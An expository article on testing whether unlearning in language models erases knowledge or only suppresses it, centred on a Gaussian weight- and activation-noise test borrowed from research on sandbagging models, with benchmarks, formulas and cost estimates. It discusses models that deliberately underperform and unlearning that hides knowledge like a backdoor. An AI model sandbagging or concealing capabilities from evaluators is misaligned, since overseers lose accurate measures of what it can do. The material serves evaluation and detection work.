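# Adding Random Noise to an Unlearned Model to Test for Suppressed Knowledge

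## What unlearning is meant to remove, and why low accuracy does not prove removal

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer shows some chosen knowledge, without retraining it from scratch. Most recent work concerns large language models, which learn to predict text from enormous amounts of writing and store what they learn in billions of numbers called weights. The training text includes private details, copyrighted books and technical material that could help someone build a weapon. Privacy laws such as the European Union's GDPR and California's CCPA also give people a right to have their data deleted. Removing specific knowledge from a trained model is hard, and so is checking that it is gone. A model that fails every question on the targeted material may have lost the knowledge, or may only have stopped expressing it. One proposed way to tell these cases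 apart is to add random noise to the model and see whether correct answers return.

*Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) divides the training data into a forget set, which the model should lose, and a retain set, which is everything else. The ideal result is the model that training on the retain set alone would have produced. The literature calls this the retrained model, retain model or oracle, but "never-trained control" is the best description because it shows how a model performs without the material. The control will rarely score zero, since guessing and general knowledge let it get some answers right, so unlearning should lower accuracy to the control's level and no further. Training the control takes as much compute as the original training, which is why people use unlearning instead and why so many experiments on language models have no control.

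### What the common methods do to a model

Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts the next word. Gradient ascent runs this backwards on the forget set, nudging the weights in whatever direction raises the loss. Used alone it wrecks the model: Zhang and colleagues saw general performance drop quickly to zero and the output turn to gibberish, because the push stays just as strong on material the model already gets wrong. The usual remedy, GradDiff (gradient difference), adds a second term that rewards good predictions on the retain set:

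$$L = -L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha L_{\text{retain}}$$

where α sets how much the retain set counts.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) adapts methods that train chatbots to prefer one answer over another, but uses only the answers to avoid. Its loss compares the probability the model now gives a forget-set answer with the probability the original model gave it. The gradient shrinks as the first probability falls far below the second, which makes NPO much more stable than gradient ascent. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (Dang, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) summarises SimNPO as dropping the comparison with the original model and using the answer's probability, normalised for length, with an adjustable margin.

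*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which works on activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes as it reads. RMU picks one random direction and trains only three of the model's layers, until text from the forget set produces large activations along that direction at a chosen layer. Later layers cannot process these activations correctly. A second loss term keeps the activations on ordinary text close to their original values.

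All of these losses score the model's outputs or the activations at one layer. None measures whether the fact is still recoverable from the weights, so a small change that blocks the answer lowers the loss just as well as a deep change that destroys the fact. Dang and colleagues compare unlearning to planting a backdoor: the model learns to treat words from the forget set as a trigger for scrambled processing. In their experiments, a single such word in an otherwise harmless question was enough to disrupt the answer. They conclude that current methods hide knowledge rather than erase it.

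### Two test sets

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on knowledge that is close to dangerous but does not include recipes. *Distinguishable Deletion*, a 2026 paper, counts about 1,270 questions in biology, 1,990 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. Li and colleagues used RMU to lower the score of Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, from 63.7% to 31.2% on the biology questions and from 44.0% to 28.2% on cybersecurity. Its score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, fell from 58.1% to 57.1%.

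Those numbers don't prove that unlearning succeeded, because there is no control to compare them with. Deeb and Roger (2024) point out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that a model that never had the knowledge is hard to obtain because pretraining is expensive. The 25% chance level is a poor substitute, since WMDP includes questions that test skills as well as facts, and a model with decent general biology knowledge can sometimes rule out a wrong option. The roughly six points between 25% and 31.2% could therefore reflect leftover hazardous knowledge or what any competent model would get.

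*TOFU*, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), solves this by using GPT-4 to write profiles of 200 fictitious authors, with 20 questions and answers on each. It then fine-tunes ordinary models (gives them a further, shorter round of training) on all 4,000 pairs. The forget set is 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Because no pretraining text mentions these people, fine-tuning the same starting model on only the remaining authors gives a control that never trained on the forget set, with modest compute.

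Before Llama-2-7B had seen any of the invented authors, it scored 0.36 on a measure of word overlap with the correct answers, compared with 0.98 after fine-tuning. The initial score was presumably this high because a plausible sentence about an author shares many words with the right one. Maini and colleagues therefore compare the unlearned model with the control instead of checking whether it scores low. They measure the probability each model assigns to wrong answers relative to a paraphrase of the right one, then run a statistical test on whether the two sets of values differ. On the 1% forget set, none of their four baseline methods, including GradDiff, produced a model that was statistically indistinguishable from the control.

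TOFU also has weaknesses. Its 1% split has only 40 questions, so one answer changes accuracy by 2.5 percentage points, yet *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) runs its adversarial tests on that split. Deeb and Roger also warn that facts learned in late fine-tuning may respond differently to unlearning than facts learned in pretraining.

### Suppressed and removed knowledge

Suppressed knowledge still sits in the weights although the model does not express it. Removed knowledge is no longer recoverable from the weights at all. Deeb and Roger give the second idea an exact form. Take a question nobody could answer by inference, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, and call the true answer *Y*. Write θ for the weights after training and *U*(θ) for the weights after unlearning. The information is gone if and only if

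$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0,$$

where *I* is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity tells you about another. In plain words, somebody free to examine the unlearned weights by any means whatever would do no better than a coin toss. It is a demanding standard, and nobody can measure it directly. What a tester can do is try to get the answer out. Success proves that the knowledge was there, while failure counts only against the method the tester tried.

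A survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), adds a middle case in which the internal representation of the knowledge is weakened but still present, and concludes that many existing methods only suppress behaviour. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) shows that a feature can be suppressed without changing how the model represents it. In a small model with an encoder that represents features of the input and a decoder that outputs them, retraining the decoder and its bias was enough to suppress a feature in the output, with no change to the encoder.

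Something similar happens in language models. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes an experiment with questions about invented authors, in which the unlearned model had largely stopped producing the sentence that normally contains the answer. When given that sentence up to the point where the name belonged, the model filled in the correct name about 90% of the time, so unlearning had mostly removed the phrasing rather than the name.

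It is less clear whether RMU removes knowledge. Li and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that try to predict the right answer from a model's activations. These did barely better than chance. They also ran an automated search for prompts that would force the answers out. The search succeeded on the original Yi-34B model in fewer than 50 steps but got only gibberish from the unlearned one after 2,500. Yet they concede that, with only three layers altered, RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". Deeb and Roger share this doubt, noting that hand-written jailbreaks recover harmful information from RMU models on which probes fail. This is possible because a probe can detect only information present in the activations, and the weights may hold more.

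### An experiment with a true control

*From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) made the control practical by studying image classifiers small enough to retrain as often as needed. Its main network, ResNet-18, has about 11 million weights and trains in roughly three hours on one graphics card. The data was CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes, and the forget set was 500 pictures of airplanes.

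The choice of the 500 airplanes mattered because a typical airplane is easy to recognise whether or not the network has trained on it. The control scores close to 100% on a forget set of typical pictures, which leaves nothing to detect. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore chose the most atypical airplanes, which a network tends to get right only if it has seen them. The control scored about 50% on these.

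They used each of a range of methods to unlearn the 500 pictures from the original network. Several methods brought forget-set accuracy down to around 50%, about the same as the control. Then they fine-tuned every network, including the control, for ten more passes over only the retain set, which contains none of the forgotten pictures. For several methods, accuracy on the forgotten pictures jumped to nearly 100%, while the control stayed at about 50%.

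Relapse was worst with SCRUB, which drives the network's predictions on the forget set away from its original ones; Circuit Breakers, which does the same to internal representations; and Random Relabeling, which retrains on wrong labels. Other methods pruned weights at random, halved all of them, or damped those most important to the forget set. Adding TAR, a method designed to withstand later fine-tuning, gave no extra protection. Two of the simplest methods, which keep training on the retain set with a penalty that shrinks the weights, held up better, but accuracy for one of them, Catastrophic Forgetting, still rose from 42% to 66%.

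The best predictor of relapse was how far unlearning had moved the weights. Models whose weights stayed close to their original values recovered their accuracy on the forgotten pictures, while those whose weights had moved far mostly did not. Siddiqui and colleagues used this finding to design new methods, one of which adds Gaussian noise to every weight and then fine-tunes on the retain set. Under the same attack, its forget-set accuracy rose only from 46% to 59%. This method uses noise to erase knowledge, whereas the test described below uses it to detect suppressed knowledge. The methods that resisted the attack best also lost the most accuracy on ordinary test pictures.

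A more conventional check, a simple membership-inference attack, would have missed most of this. The attack uses a network's errors to predict whether a given picture was in its training data. Siddiqui and colleagues found that it was right 52.2% of the time on the control and 51.6% on the SCRUB network, compared with 50% by chance. By that measure, the SCRUB network had forgotten perfectly.

The result held on CIFAR-100 and, less strongly, on Imagenette, a set of higher-resolution photographs. It concerns particular pictures in small networks, where the forget set and retain set are clearly separate. Knowledge in a language model is harder to separate, and a model may infer a fact from others it was supposed to keep. Still, *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) also reports that supposedly erased knowledge persisted in a network's weights and resurfaced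 after fine-tuning, even when the fine-tuning data was unrelated to the target.

### The logic of the test, and the case for noise

The experiment works because both networks went through the same treatment. Fine-tuning might have taught the network something useful about odd airplanes in general, but then the control would have improved too. With *A* for forget-set accuracy before the change and *A′* for accuracy after it, the quantity to look at is

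$$(A'_{\text{unlearned}} - A_{\text{unlearned}}) - (A'_{\text{control}} - A_{\text{control}}).$$

On CIFAR-10 this difference is nearly 50 points for the worst methods. On Imagenette it is just under 12 points for SCRUB, whose accuracy rose from 85.7% to 93.4% while the control's fell from 67.5% to 63.5%. Any other change to the model can replace fine-tuning in this test, as long as it does not itself supply the answers. Without a control, the tester has to rule that out another way. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned on some of the forgotten facts and tested on others that nobody could infer from them, which recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy.

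In the noise test, the tester adds a small random number, drawn from a Gaussian distribution, to each of the model's weights or activations, asks the forget-set questions again, and repeats this at several noise scales. Noise should not improve a control model that was never trained on the forget data. If an unlearned model improves at some scale before larger noise degrades it, the noise probably disrupted whatever was suppressing the knowledge. The tester needs the weights and a set of questions to score, but no forget data to train on, no gradients and no training run, so the test takes little compute even on a large model. Random noise also contains no information about the forget set, which makes it hard to argue that the tester taught the model the answers. However, because the noise is not directed at the suppressed knowledge, a model that shows no improvement may still contain it.

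## How the noise is added and its scale swept

The most fully described version of the noise test comes from research on sandbagging models, which have been prompted, trained or given an incentive to score below their ability. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) added Gaussian noise to the weights of such models and found that accuracy rose in many of them. The procedure does not depend on why a model scores badly, so a tester can run it on an unlearned model and change only the questions.

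Write θ for all the weights of the model, laid out as one long list of numbers. Write ε for a second list of the same length, in which every entry is an independent random draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one. The noised model is

$$\theta' = \theta + \sigma\,\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I),$$

where σ is the noise scale. With σ = 0.001, a weight of 0.020 ends up between 0.019 and 0.021 about two times in three. The test then runs as follows:

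1. Score the original model on the forget-set questions. This gives the baseline accuracy, *b*.
2. Pick a noise scale and a random seed, draw ε, and form θ′.
3. Ask the noised model the same questions, with the same prompts and the same rule for reading off its answers.
4. Put the original weights back.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every scale and every seed.
6. Find the highest accuracy, *m*, that any noised model reached, and compare it with *b*.

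The tester should also run the same loop on the never-trained control, if there is one. Scoring some retain-set questions at each scale helps too, because it shows where the noise starts to break the model in general.

If the tester forgets step 4, each round adds new noise on top of the old, and after 25 rounds the real noise scale is five times the intended one. Subtracting the noise does not reliably restore the original weights, because language models usually store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so rounding changes the noise both when it is added and when it is subtracted. It is safer to keep a clean copy of the weights. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) add the same kind of noise to ordinary models to search for better ones, and write it as ε(*s*), where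 *s* is the seed. The seed and the scale are enough to rebuild any noised model from the clean copy, so the tester doesn't need to save it.

### The settings of Tice and colleagues

Tice and colleagues swept σ from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001 and ran five trials for each model and benchmark. They measured the result with the improvement ratio

$$\varphi = \frac{m}{b},$$

which they calculated for each trial, keeping the largest of the five. The sweep includes σ = 0, so φ cannot fall below 1. A model that only gets worse under noise scores exactly 1.

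Unlearning with RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%. If noise restored all of the lost accuracy, φ would be about 2.04. A rise of four percentage points would give only 1.13. The ratio depends heavily on the baseline, since the same rise from a baseline of 5% would give 1.8. One of the sandbagging models had a φ of 10.3, which is possible only because its baseline was below 10%. A tester should therefore report *m* and *b* as well as φ.

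The sweep stops at 0.01 because the models became incoherent beyond that point. This makes sense, since many language models start training with weights whose standard deviation is about 0.02, so noise at 0.01 is already half as large as a typical starting weight. The limit may not suit other models, so a tester with an unfamiliar model should raise σ until accuracy on the retain set collapses and end the sweep there.

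Tice and colleagues chose the step of 0.0001 by trial and error on smaller versions of the experiment, balancing detail against compute, and they suspect that further work could improve it. For a version of Mistral-7B trained to answer WMDP questions well only when the prompt contains a password, they instead swept from 0 to 0.001 in steps of 0.00005, which gives 20 noise scales per seed.

The test uses five trials because random noise disrupts the underperformance only some of the time. It keeps the best trial instead of the average because an average would hide most of the effect if only one draw in five brings the answers back. However, the highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high even when nothing has changed.

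Tice and colleagues drew a new ε at every scale in every trial, so each full sweep tried 500 different directions away from the original weights. A tester could instead keep one ε per seed and change only its size. That would try only five directions, but each seed's curve would be smoother, making it easier to see whether accuracy rises over a range of neighbouring scales. With new noise at every point, one high score may be due more to the particular draw than to the scale.

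The paper writes the noise distribution as N(0, σ) in its main text, but the calculations in its appendix use σ as a standard deviation. Reading σ as the variance would make the noise ten times too strong at the top of the range, where σ is 0.01, and a hundred times too strong at the bottom.

### Why one noise scale does not suit every layer

A model's weights sit in many separate matrices, and the typical size of a weight differs from one matrix to another. Adding noise with the same σ everywhere therefore changes some matrices much more than others in relative terms. If *W* is a matrix whose weights have a typical (root-mean-square) size *s*, and Δ*W* is the noise added to it, then

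$$\frac{\|\Delta W\|}{\|W\|} \approx \frac{\sigma}{s},$$

where the double bars stand for the overall size of a matrix, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. With σ = 0.005, a matrix with typical weights of 0.02 changes by about 25%. One with typical weights of 0.005 changes by about 100%, so the noise is as large as the matrix itself.

This ratio matters because of a result by Bernstein and colleagues from 2020, which Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, use to argue that small changes in weights can cause large changes in behaviour. For a plain network with *L* layers, the relative change in the output for an input *x* is at most

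$$C\left[\prod_{k=1}^{L}\left(1+\frac{\|\Delta W_k\|}{\|W_k\|}\right)-1\right],$$

where *C* is a constant that depends on the network. Each layer contributes through its relative change, and the contributions multiply. In a network of 32 layers, a 1% change in every layer makes the bracket about 0.37, and a 5% change makes it about 3.8. Five times as much noise raises the limit tenfold. This is an upper limit and not a prediction, and it was derived for simpler networks than language models, but it fits the way accuracy tends to hold up under small noise and then fall away quickly.

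Alkhatib and colleagues also tested the damage from changing only one layer. They flipped the signs of randomly chosen weights in the first layer of five image models, keeping the total change within 2% of the size of all the weights together. Accuracy fell by 12 to 82 points, depending on the model. A small change to the model as a whole can be a very large change to one layer, so σ/*s* is worth checking for each matrix before a sweep.

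An alternative is to scale the noise to each matrix's own spread:

$$W_k' = W_k + \lambda\, s_k\, \varepsilon_k,$$

where *s*ₖ is the standard deviation of the weights in matrix *k*, and λ replaces σ as the number to sweep. At λ = 0.1, every matrix receives noise equal to 10% of its own spread. This stops the matrices with the smallest weights from failing first and ending the sweep before the noise has had much effect on the others.

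Another option is to scale the noise to each individual weight, so that a weight *w* becomes *w*(1 + λε). *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026), which compares damaged language models with people who have lost language abilities, uses this multiplicative Gaussian noise. Its stated reasons include that the damage increases smoothly with the noise and that the noise can be added to one layer at a time. For unlearning, though, multiplicative noise has a weakness. If an unlearning method suppressed knowledge by setting weights to exactly zero, the noise would leave those weights at zero.

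### Noise through a low-rank adapter

Changing every weight in a large model 500 times is slow. Tice and colleagues used this direct method for the models they had prompted to underperform. For their other experiments they put the noise into a LoRA adapter. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a common way to fine-tune a model cheaply. It leaves a large matrix *W* alone and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

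$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA.$$

The rank *r* is the number of columns in *B* and of rows in *A*, and α is a setting that controls the adapter's strength. Tice and colleagues used *r* = 8 and filled the adapter with Gaussian noise instead of training it. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, direct noise needs about 16.8 million random numbers, whereas the adapter needs 65,536. More importantly, fast inference software such as vLLM can load an adapter alongside the model without modifying the large matrices. The adapter method changes only the model's linear layers, while the direct method changes every parameter.

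To compare the two methods, the tester has to know how much noise in the adapter corresponds to a given σ in the weights. Tice and colleagues use the relation

$$\sigma_{\text{LoRA}} = r^{1/4}\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{direct}}},$$

so that with rank 8, a direct noise scale of 0.001 becomes an adapter noise scale of about 0.053. The square root appears because the adapter multiplies two noise matrices together.

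The derivation by Tice and colleagues has a gap. Each entry of *BA* is a sum of *r* products, each with variance σ⁴_LoRA, so the entry's variance is *r*σ⁴_LoRA. Setting this equal to the direct variance, σ²_direct, would make σ_LoRA scale with *r* to the power −1/4, but they have +1/4. They get this by assuming an extra factor of *r*² on the direct side, which they call a "scaling postulate".

The factor has a simple explanation that the derivation does not mention. Standard LoRA software multiplies the adapter by α/*r*, as in the formula above. With α = 1, that divides the variance by *r*², and setting the result equal to the direct variance gives

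$$\frac{r\,\sigma_{\text{LoRA}}^4}{r^2} = \sigma_{\text{direct}}^2 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \sigma_{\text{LoRA}} = r^{1/4}\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{direct}}},$$

which is exactly their relation. It holds only for α = 1. For any other value, the true noise is α times the intended amount, so a tester who set α = 8, which cancels the division by *r*, would add eight times too much. Tice and colleagues checked the conversion by plotting both methods for Llama-3-8B on a subset of MMLU, and the results overlapped substantially. An error of eight times would probably have pulled the curves apart, so their software most likely did divide by *r*.

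Even with the right conversion, the two kinds of noise match only in variance. Direct noise changes every weight independently. Adapter noise has rank 8, so it responds to only eight directions in a layer's input and has no effect on anything at right angles to them. The same total amount of noise is therefore concentrated in those eight directions. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the strongest direction in adapter noise is about 11 times as strong as in direct noise. The average effect on an input is equal, but the adapter's effect varies far more from one draw to the next. The same σ may therefore give different results with the two methods, and a sweep through an adapter probably needs more seeds. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which tested several ways to catch models that underperform on purpose, also added its noise through LoRA adapters.

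### Noise in the activations

The tester can also leave the weights alone and add noise to the activations that the model computes for each token (a word or part of a word). If *h* is the list of activations at layer ℓ for token *t*, the noised version is

$$h'_{\ell,t} = h_{\ell,t} + R\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\|\varepsilon\|},$$

where ε is again a list of Gaussian draws. Dividing by its length leaves a random direction, and *R* sets how far the activation moves in that direction. With *d* numbers in the activation, this is nearly the same as adding noise with standard deviation σ = *R*/√*d* to each of them. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, has 3,584 numbers per token at each layer, so an *R* of 60 corresponds to a σ of about 1.

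Whether an *R* of 60 is large or negligible depends on the size of the activations, which usually increases in later layers. It is better to set *R* to fractions, such as 10%, 20% and 50%, of the average activation length at the chosen layer, measured on ordinary text. This average should leave out the first token, whose activation is often much longer than the rest.

Noise added at an early layer passes through many later layers, which can respond to it but can also amplify it until the output is nonsense, while noise added near the end has few layers left to affect. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, layer 7 of 28 is a reasonable starting point because three quarters of the layers come after it. *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Knowledge?* (2025) audits unlearned models with activation noise at layer 12 and an intensity of 0.01. Earlier layers or stronger noise turned the output into random characters,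 and later layers made the audit less effective.

The tester must also decide which tokens receive noise and whether they all receive the same noise. Adding the same random vector to every token pushes the whole text in one direction. If the tester draws new noise for each token, the model can partly average it out when it combines information across the text. The noise can also go into only one part of the prompt. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) added noise to a single sentence and then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. All eight models they tested, which had between 8 and 36 billion weights, could easily identify the sentence. For a question about forgotten material, a tester could add noise only to the words that name the subject, or only to the last token before the answer.

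Activation noise leaves the weights unchanged, so there is nothing to restore. The tester can also try many seeds at once by giving each copy of a question in a batch its own noise. However, the noise disturbs only what passes through the chosen layer, and testing several layers multiplies the number of runs.

### What a sweep costs

A full sweep takes a lot of compute, even though each evaluation under noise takes little. Five seeds and 100 noise scales require 500 evaluations per benchmark, plus one for the baseline. For the roughly 1,270 biology questions in WMDP, the model must answer about 635,000 questions. Running the never-trained control doubles that.

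Tice and colleagues reduced the computation needed by using small representative subsets of MMLU and of a set of school science questions, and a shortened version of WMDP. Each of their 15 combinations of model and multiple-choice benchmark still took about 500 minutes on one Nvidia A100 graphics card, and maths problems with written-out reasoning took about five times as long. They estimate the whole project's computing bill at $2,600. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* found the method computationally demanding on long, multi-step tasks, since every scale and seed requires a complete new attempt.

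A coarse-to-fine sweep takes much less compute. The tester first tries a few widely spaced scales, then looks closely around the best one. The first scales should increase by roughly constant multiples instead of equal steps, because the useful range differs so much between models. Tice and colleagues picked 0.0004 as the best scale for Mistral-7B on MMLU, 0.0012 for Llama-3-8B on MMLU, and 0.0052 for a password-locked DeepSeek-7B on maths problems. A grid in equal steps of 0.001 would begin well above the best scale for Mistral-7B.

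Suppose the tester first tries seven noise scales (0.0001, 0.0002, 0.0005, 0.001, 0.002, 0.005 and 0.01) with five seeds each on a sample of 200 questions, which requires 7,000 answers from the model. Testing ten finer scales around the best result, with five seeds each on all 1,270 questions, adds another 63,500. The total of 70,500 is about a ninth of the full sweep.

A coarse sweep would miss a narrow accuracy bump between two of its scales, or one that appears only for a rare draw of the noise. With 200 questions and accuracy near 25%, the standard error is about three percentage points, so the first stage would also miss small rises or produce false ones. Finding nothing in a coarse sweep is therefore weaker evidence against suppressed knowledge than finding nothing in a full sweep.

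Fine-tuning is the obvious alternative. To compare the computation it needs, Gan and Isola use the standard estimate that a model with *P* weights takes about 2*PL* arithmetic operations to read a text of *L* tokens, and that the backward pass, which works out how to change the weights, takes another 4*PL*. One training example therefore takes three times as much computation as one test question of the same length. The table assumes a fine-tuning run with 1,000 examples and five passes over them, followed by one test on all 1,270 questions.

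| Test | Cost in units of *PL* |
|---|---|
| Full noise sweep | 1,270,000 |
| Coarse-to-fine noise sweep | 141,000 |
| One fine-tuning run | 32,500 |
| Five fine-tuning runs with different settings | 163,000 |

By this count, the full sweep uses about 39 times as much compute as one short fine-tuning run, and the coarse-to-fine sweep uses about four times as much. But finding a good learning rate for fine-tuning usually takes a few attempts, and five attempts would use slightly more compute than the coarse-to-fine sweep.

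The noise test has practical advantages that the count leaves out. It uses less memory because it never computes gradients. Its runs are also independent, so a tester with enough hardware can do them all at once, whereas a fine-tuning run has to take its steps in sequence. Gan and Isola tried 2,000 noised versions of a seven-billion-weight model in 3.2 minutes on a cluster of 200 Nvidia GH200 chips.

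## Why random noise might disturb suppression and spare the knowledge

Random noise could bring forgotten answers back in two ways. It could roughly reverse the change that unlearning made to the weights, or it could disrupt whatever suppresses the answers while leaving enough of the knowledge intact to use. Reversal is very unlikely because a random change to so many weights is almost always nearly perpendicular to the change that would undo unlearning. The case for the test therefore depends on disruption, which can work only if the suppression is more fragile than the knowledge.

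### Why noise cannot undo the edit

Suppose the edit Δ, the unlearned weights minus the original weights, has norm ‖Δ‖ (overall length) 1. That is a modest edit. In a model with seven billion weights and 32 layers, three layers hold about 650 million weights, and changing each by 0.0001 gives an edit of norm 2.5.

Noise with σ = 0.005 on seven billion weights has a norm of about

$$\sigma\sqrt{d} = 0.005 \times \sqrt{7\times 10^9} \approx 418,$$

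where *d* is the number of weights. The noise is over 400 times as long as the edit, so it might seem certain to swamp it. But only the part of the noise that points back along the edit can cancel it, and that part is

$$\sigma\,\varepsilon\cdot\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|} \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

The noise's component along the edit, measured in units of the edit's length, is a single Gaussian number with a standard deviation of 0.005, however many weights the model has. Cancelling the edit would require a value of −1, which is 200 standard deviations from the mean and has a probability below one in 10^8,600. The best of 500 draws would undo about 1.5% of the edit. Almost all of the noise is in directions unrelated to the edit, so the distance to the original weights grows from 1 to about 418.

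Noise adds to the unlearning edit without erasing it, so the edit can still have the larger effect on the output even though noise moves each weight by about 0.005 and the edit moved each by only 0.0001. The many small changes in an edit combine to produce a particular response to one kind of input, while the contributions of the noise mostly cancel each other. For example, suppose a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights receives an activation *x*. Noise at σ = 0.005 adds a random vector about 0.32 times as long as *x* to the output. The noise matrix has a norm of about 20, but an edit of norm 1 can add a vector as long as *x* itself if it is concentrated on a direction that forget-set activations share. The same effect protects the stored knowledge, so a model can still answer questions after this much noise is added.

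### What disruption requires

If the suppression and the knowledge both survive small amounts of noise, the outcome depends on which fails first as the noise grows. Let σₛ be the noise scale at which the suppression fails and σₖ the scale at which the knowledge becomes unusable. An accuracy bump can appear only if σₛ is smaller than σₖ, and only at scales between the two. If σₖ is smaller, accuracy just falls, as it would in a model that had lost the knowledge.

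The main reason to expect suppression to fail first is that it gets much less training than the knowledge. A model learns most of what it knows from an enormous amount of text, where many facts recur in different wordings. Dang and colleagues used only 500 training steps of four examples each for unlearning. Such a brief edit may depend on a narrow change in the model, and there is some evidence that it does. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that unlearning works by shifting a model's focus away from the key words in a question. Emphasising those words in the prompt, with the weights unchanged, recovered about twice as much supposedly unlearned knowledge as randomly sampling answers from the same model. If suppression is largely misplaced focus, disturbing that focus could bring back the answer without affecting the stored fact.

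*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reports small gains from adding random vectors to an unlearned model's activations, and similarly suggests that large enough perturbations partly dilute the unlearning signal. The gains were much smaller and less consistent than those from a vector computed from the model's own activations, so any dilution was slight.

The argument from training time does not apply to every forget set. Material that people want removed, such as one person's private details, is often rare in the training text, and a model may learn rare facts only weakly. The argument is weaker still for TOFU's invented authors, because the model learned about them in a short fine-tuning run. There is no obvious reason for that knowledge to withstand noise better than the suppression added by a second short run.

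### What the slope and curvature of the loss allow

For small noise, the effect can be worked out with calculus. Let *L*(θ) be the average loss on the correct answers to the forget-set questions, so that *L* falls when the model moves towards the right answers. (Some unlearning papers use "forget loss" for the reverse quantity, which is low when the model has forgotten.) A Taylor expansion to second order gives

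$$L(\theta+\sigma\varepsilon) \approx L(\theta) + \sigma\, g^{\top}\varepsilon + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\varepsilon^{\top}H\varepsilon.$$

Here *g* is the gradient, the slope of the loss along each weight. *H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope changes. Positive curvature means the model sits in a valley of the loss, and negative curvature means it sits on a ridge or a peak.

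Averaging over many noise draws removes the gradient term, because each entry of ε has mean zero. In the last term, the product of two different entries of ε also averages to zero, while the square of any one entry averages to one. Only the diagonal of *H* survives, and the sum of the diagonal is the trace:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[L(\theta+\sigma\varepsilon)] - L(\theta) \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H).$$

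So noise lowers the average forget loss only if the curvature, summed over all the weights, is negative.

Zhang, Li and Ju (2023), in *Noise Stability Optimization for Finding Flat Minima*, checked this formula on networks they had just fine-tuned. The average change in loss over 100 draws of Gaussian weight noise differed by less than 3% from the value computed from the Hessian, although the usable range of σ varied between architectures because their weights differ in size. They measured the loss on the networks' own training data, where it was already close to a minimum. An unlearned model differs because unlearning deliberately raised its loss on the forget set.

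That doesn't guarantee negative curvature. At a minimum of the GradDiff loss, the curvature of the combined loss cannot be negative in any direction. With α again as the weight on the retain set, this gives

$$\mathrm{tr}(H_{\text{forget}}) \le \alpha\,\mathrm{tr}(H_{\text{retain}}).$$

This gives an upper bound on the forget-set curvature but doesn't determine its sign. Gradient ascent on its own need not end at a peak either, because the loss grows without limit as the probability of the right answer approaches zero, and a run usually stops after a fixed number of steps.

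Suppression can also be fragile even when the curvature summed over all weights is positive. Suppose the curvature is −1,000 along a single direction that controls the suppression, while the other seven billion directions have an average curvature of 0.00001. Those add up to 70,000, so the trace is positive and noise raises the forget loss on average. A tester who moved the weights along the sensitive direction would see the loss fall.

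### How far a lucky draw can go

An individual draw can do better than the average. The gradient term σ*g*ᵀε is a Gaussian number with standard deviation σ‖*g*‖, so some draws happen to move the weights downhill. Among *N* draws at the same scale, the best lowers the loss by roughly

$$\sigma\,\|g\|\sqrt{2\ln N}.$$

The formula overestimates the gain most when *N* is small. For five draws it gives 1.8 standard deviations, while the true average is 1.2. For 500 draws it gives 3.5, and the true average is 3.0. Going from five draws to 500 therefore multiplies the gain by only about 2.6.

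This gain grows in proportion to σ, while the cost from positive curvature grows with σ². Taking one from the other gives a curve that rises and then falls, with its peak at

$$\sigma^* = \frac{\|g\|\sqrt{2\ln N}}{\mathrm{tr}(H)}, \qquad \text{gain} = \frac{\|g\|^2\ln N}{\mathrm{tr}(H)}.$$

An improvement at an intermediate noise scale can come from picking the best of several noise draws, even without suppression. A never-trained control also has a gradient on the forget-set questions, so it can improve by chance in the same way.

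However, the improvement from luck is probably small. If noise at σ = 0.001 raises a model's average loss by 0.1, the trace is 200,000. With a gradient norm of 1, a common cap in training, the best of five draws lowers the loss by about 0.000008. With a gradient norm of 100, it lowers the loss by 0.08, which would raise the probability of a right answer from 25% to about 27%. Luck can't explain a jump of 20 or 30 points, so noise that produced one would have to be breaking something in the model.

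Zhang, Li and Ju also apply each noise vector twice, once added and once subtracted. Averaging the two losses cancels the gradient term and leaves only the curvature, while half their difference gives the gradient term. A tester could do the same to tell how much of a small improvement came from noise that happened to point down the gradient. This would take twice as many evaluations but no gradient computation.

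### Where the approximation stops working

The expansion leaves out everything beyond second order. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise* (2026) gives a limit on the resulting error in the average loss. If the curvature changes at a rate of at most ρ as the weights move, the error is at most

$$\frac{\rho}{6}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\sigma\varepsilon\|^3.$$

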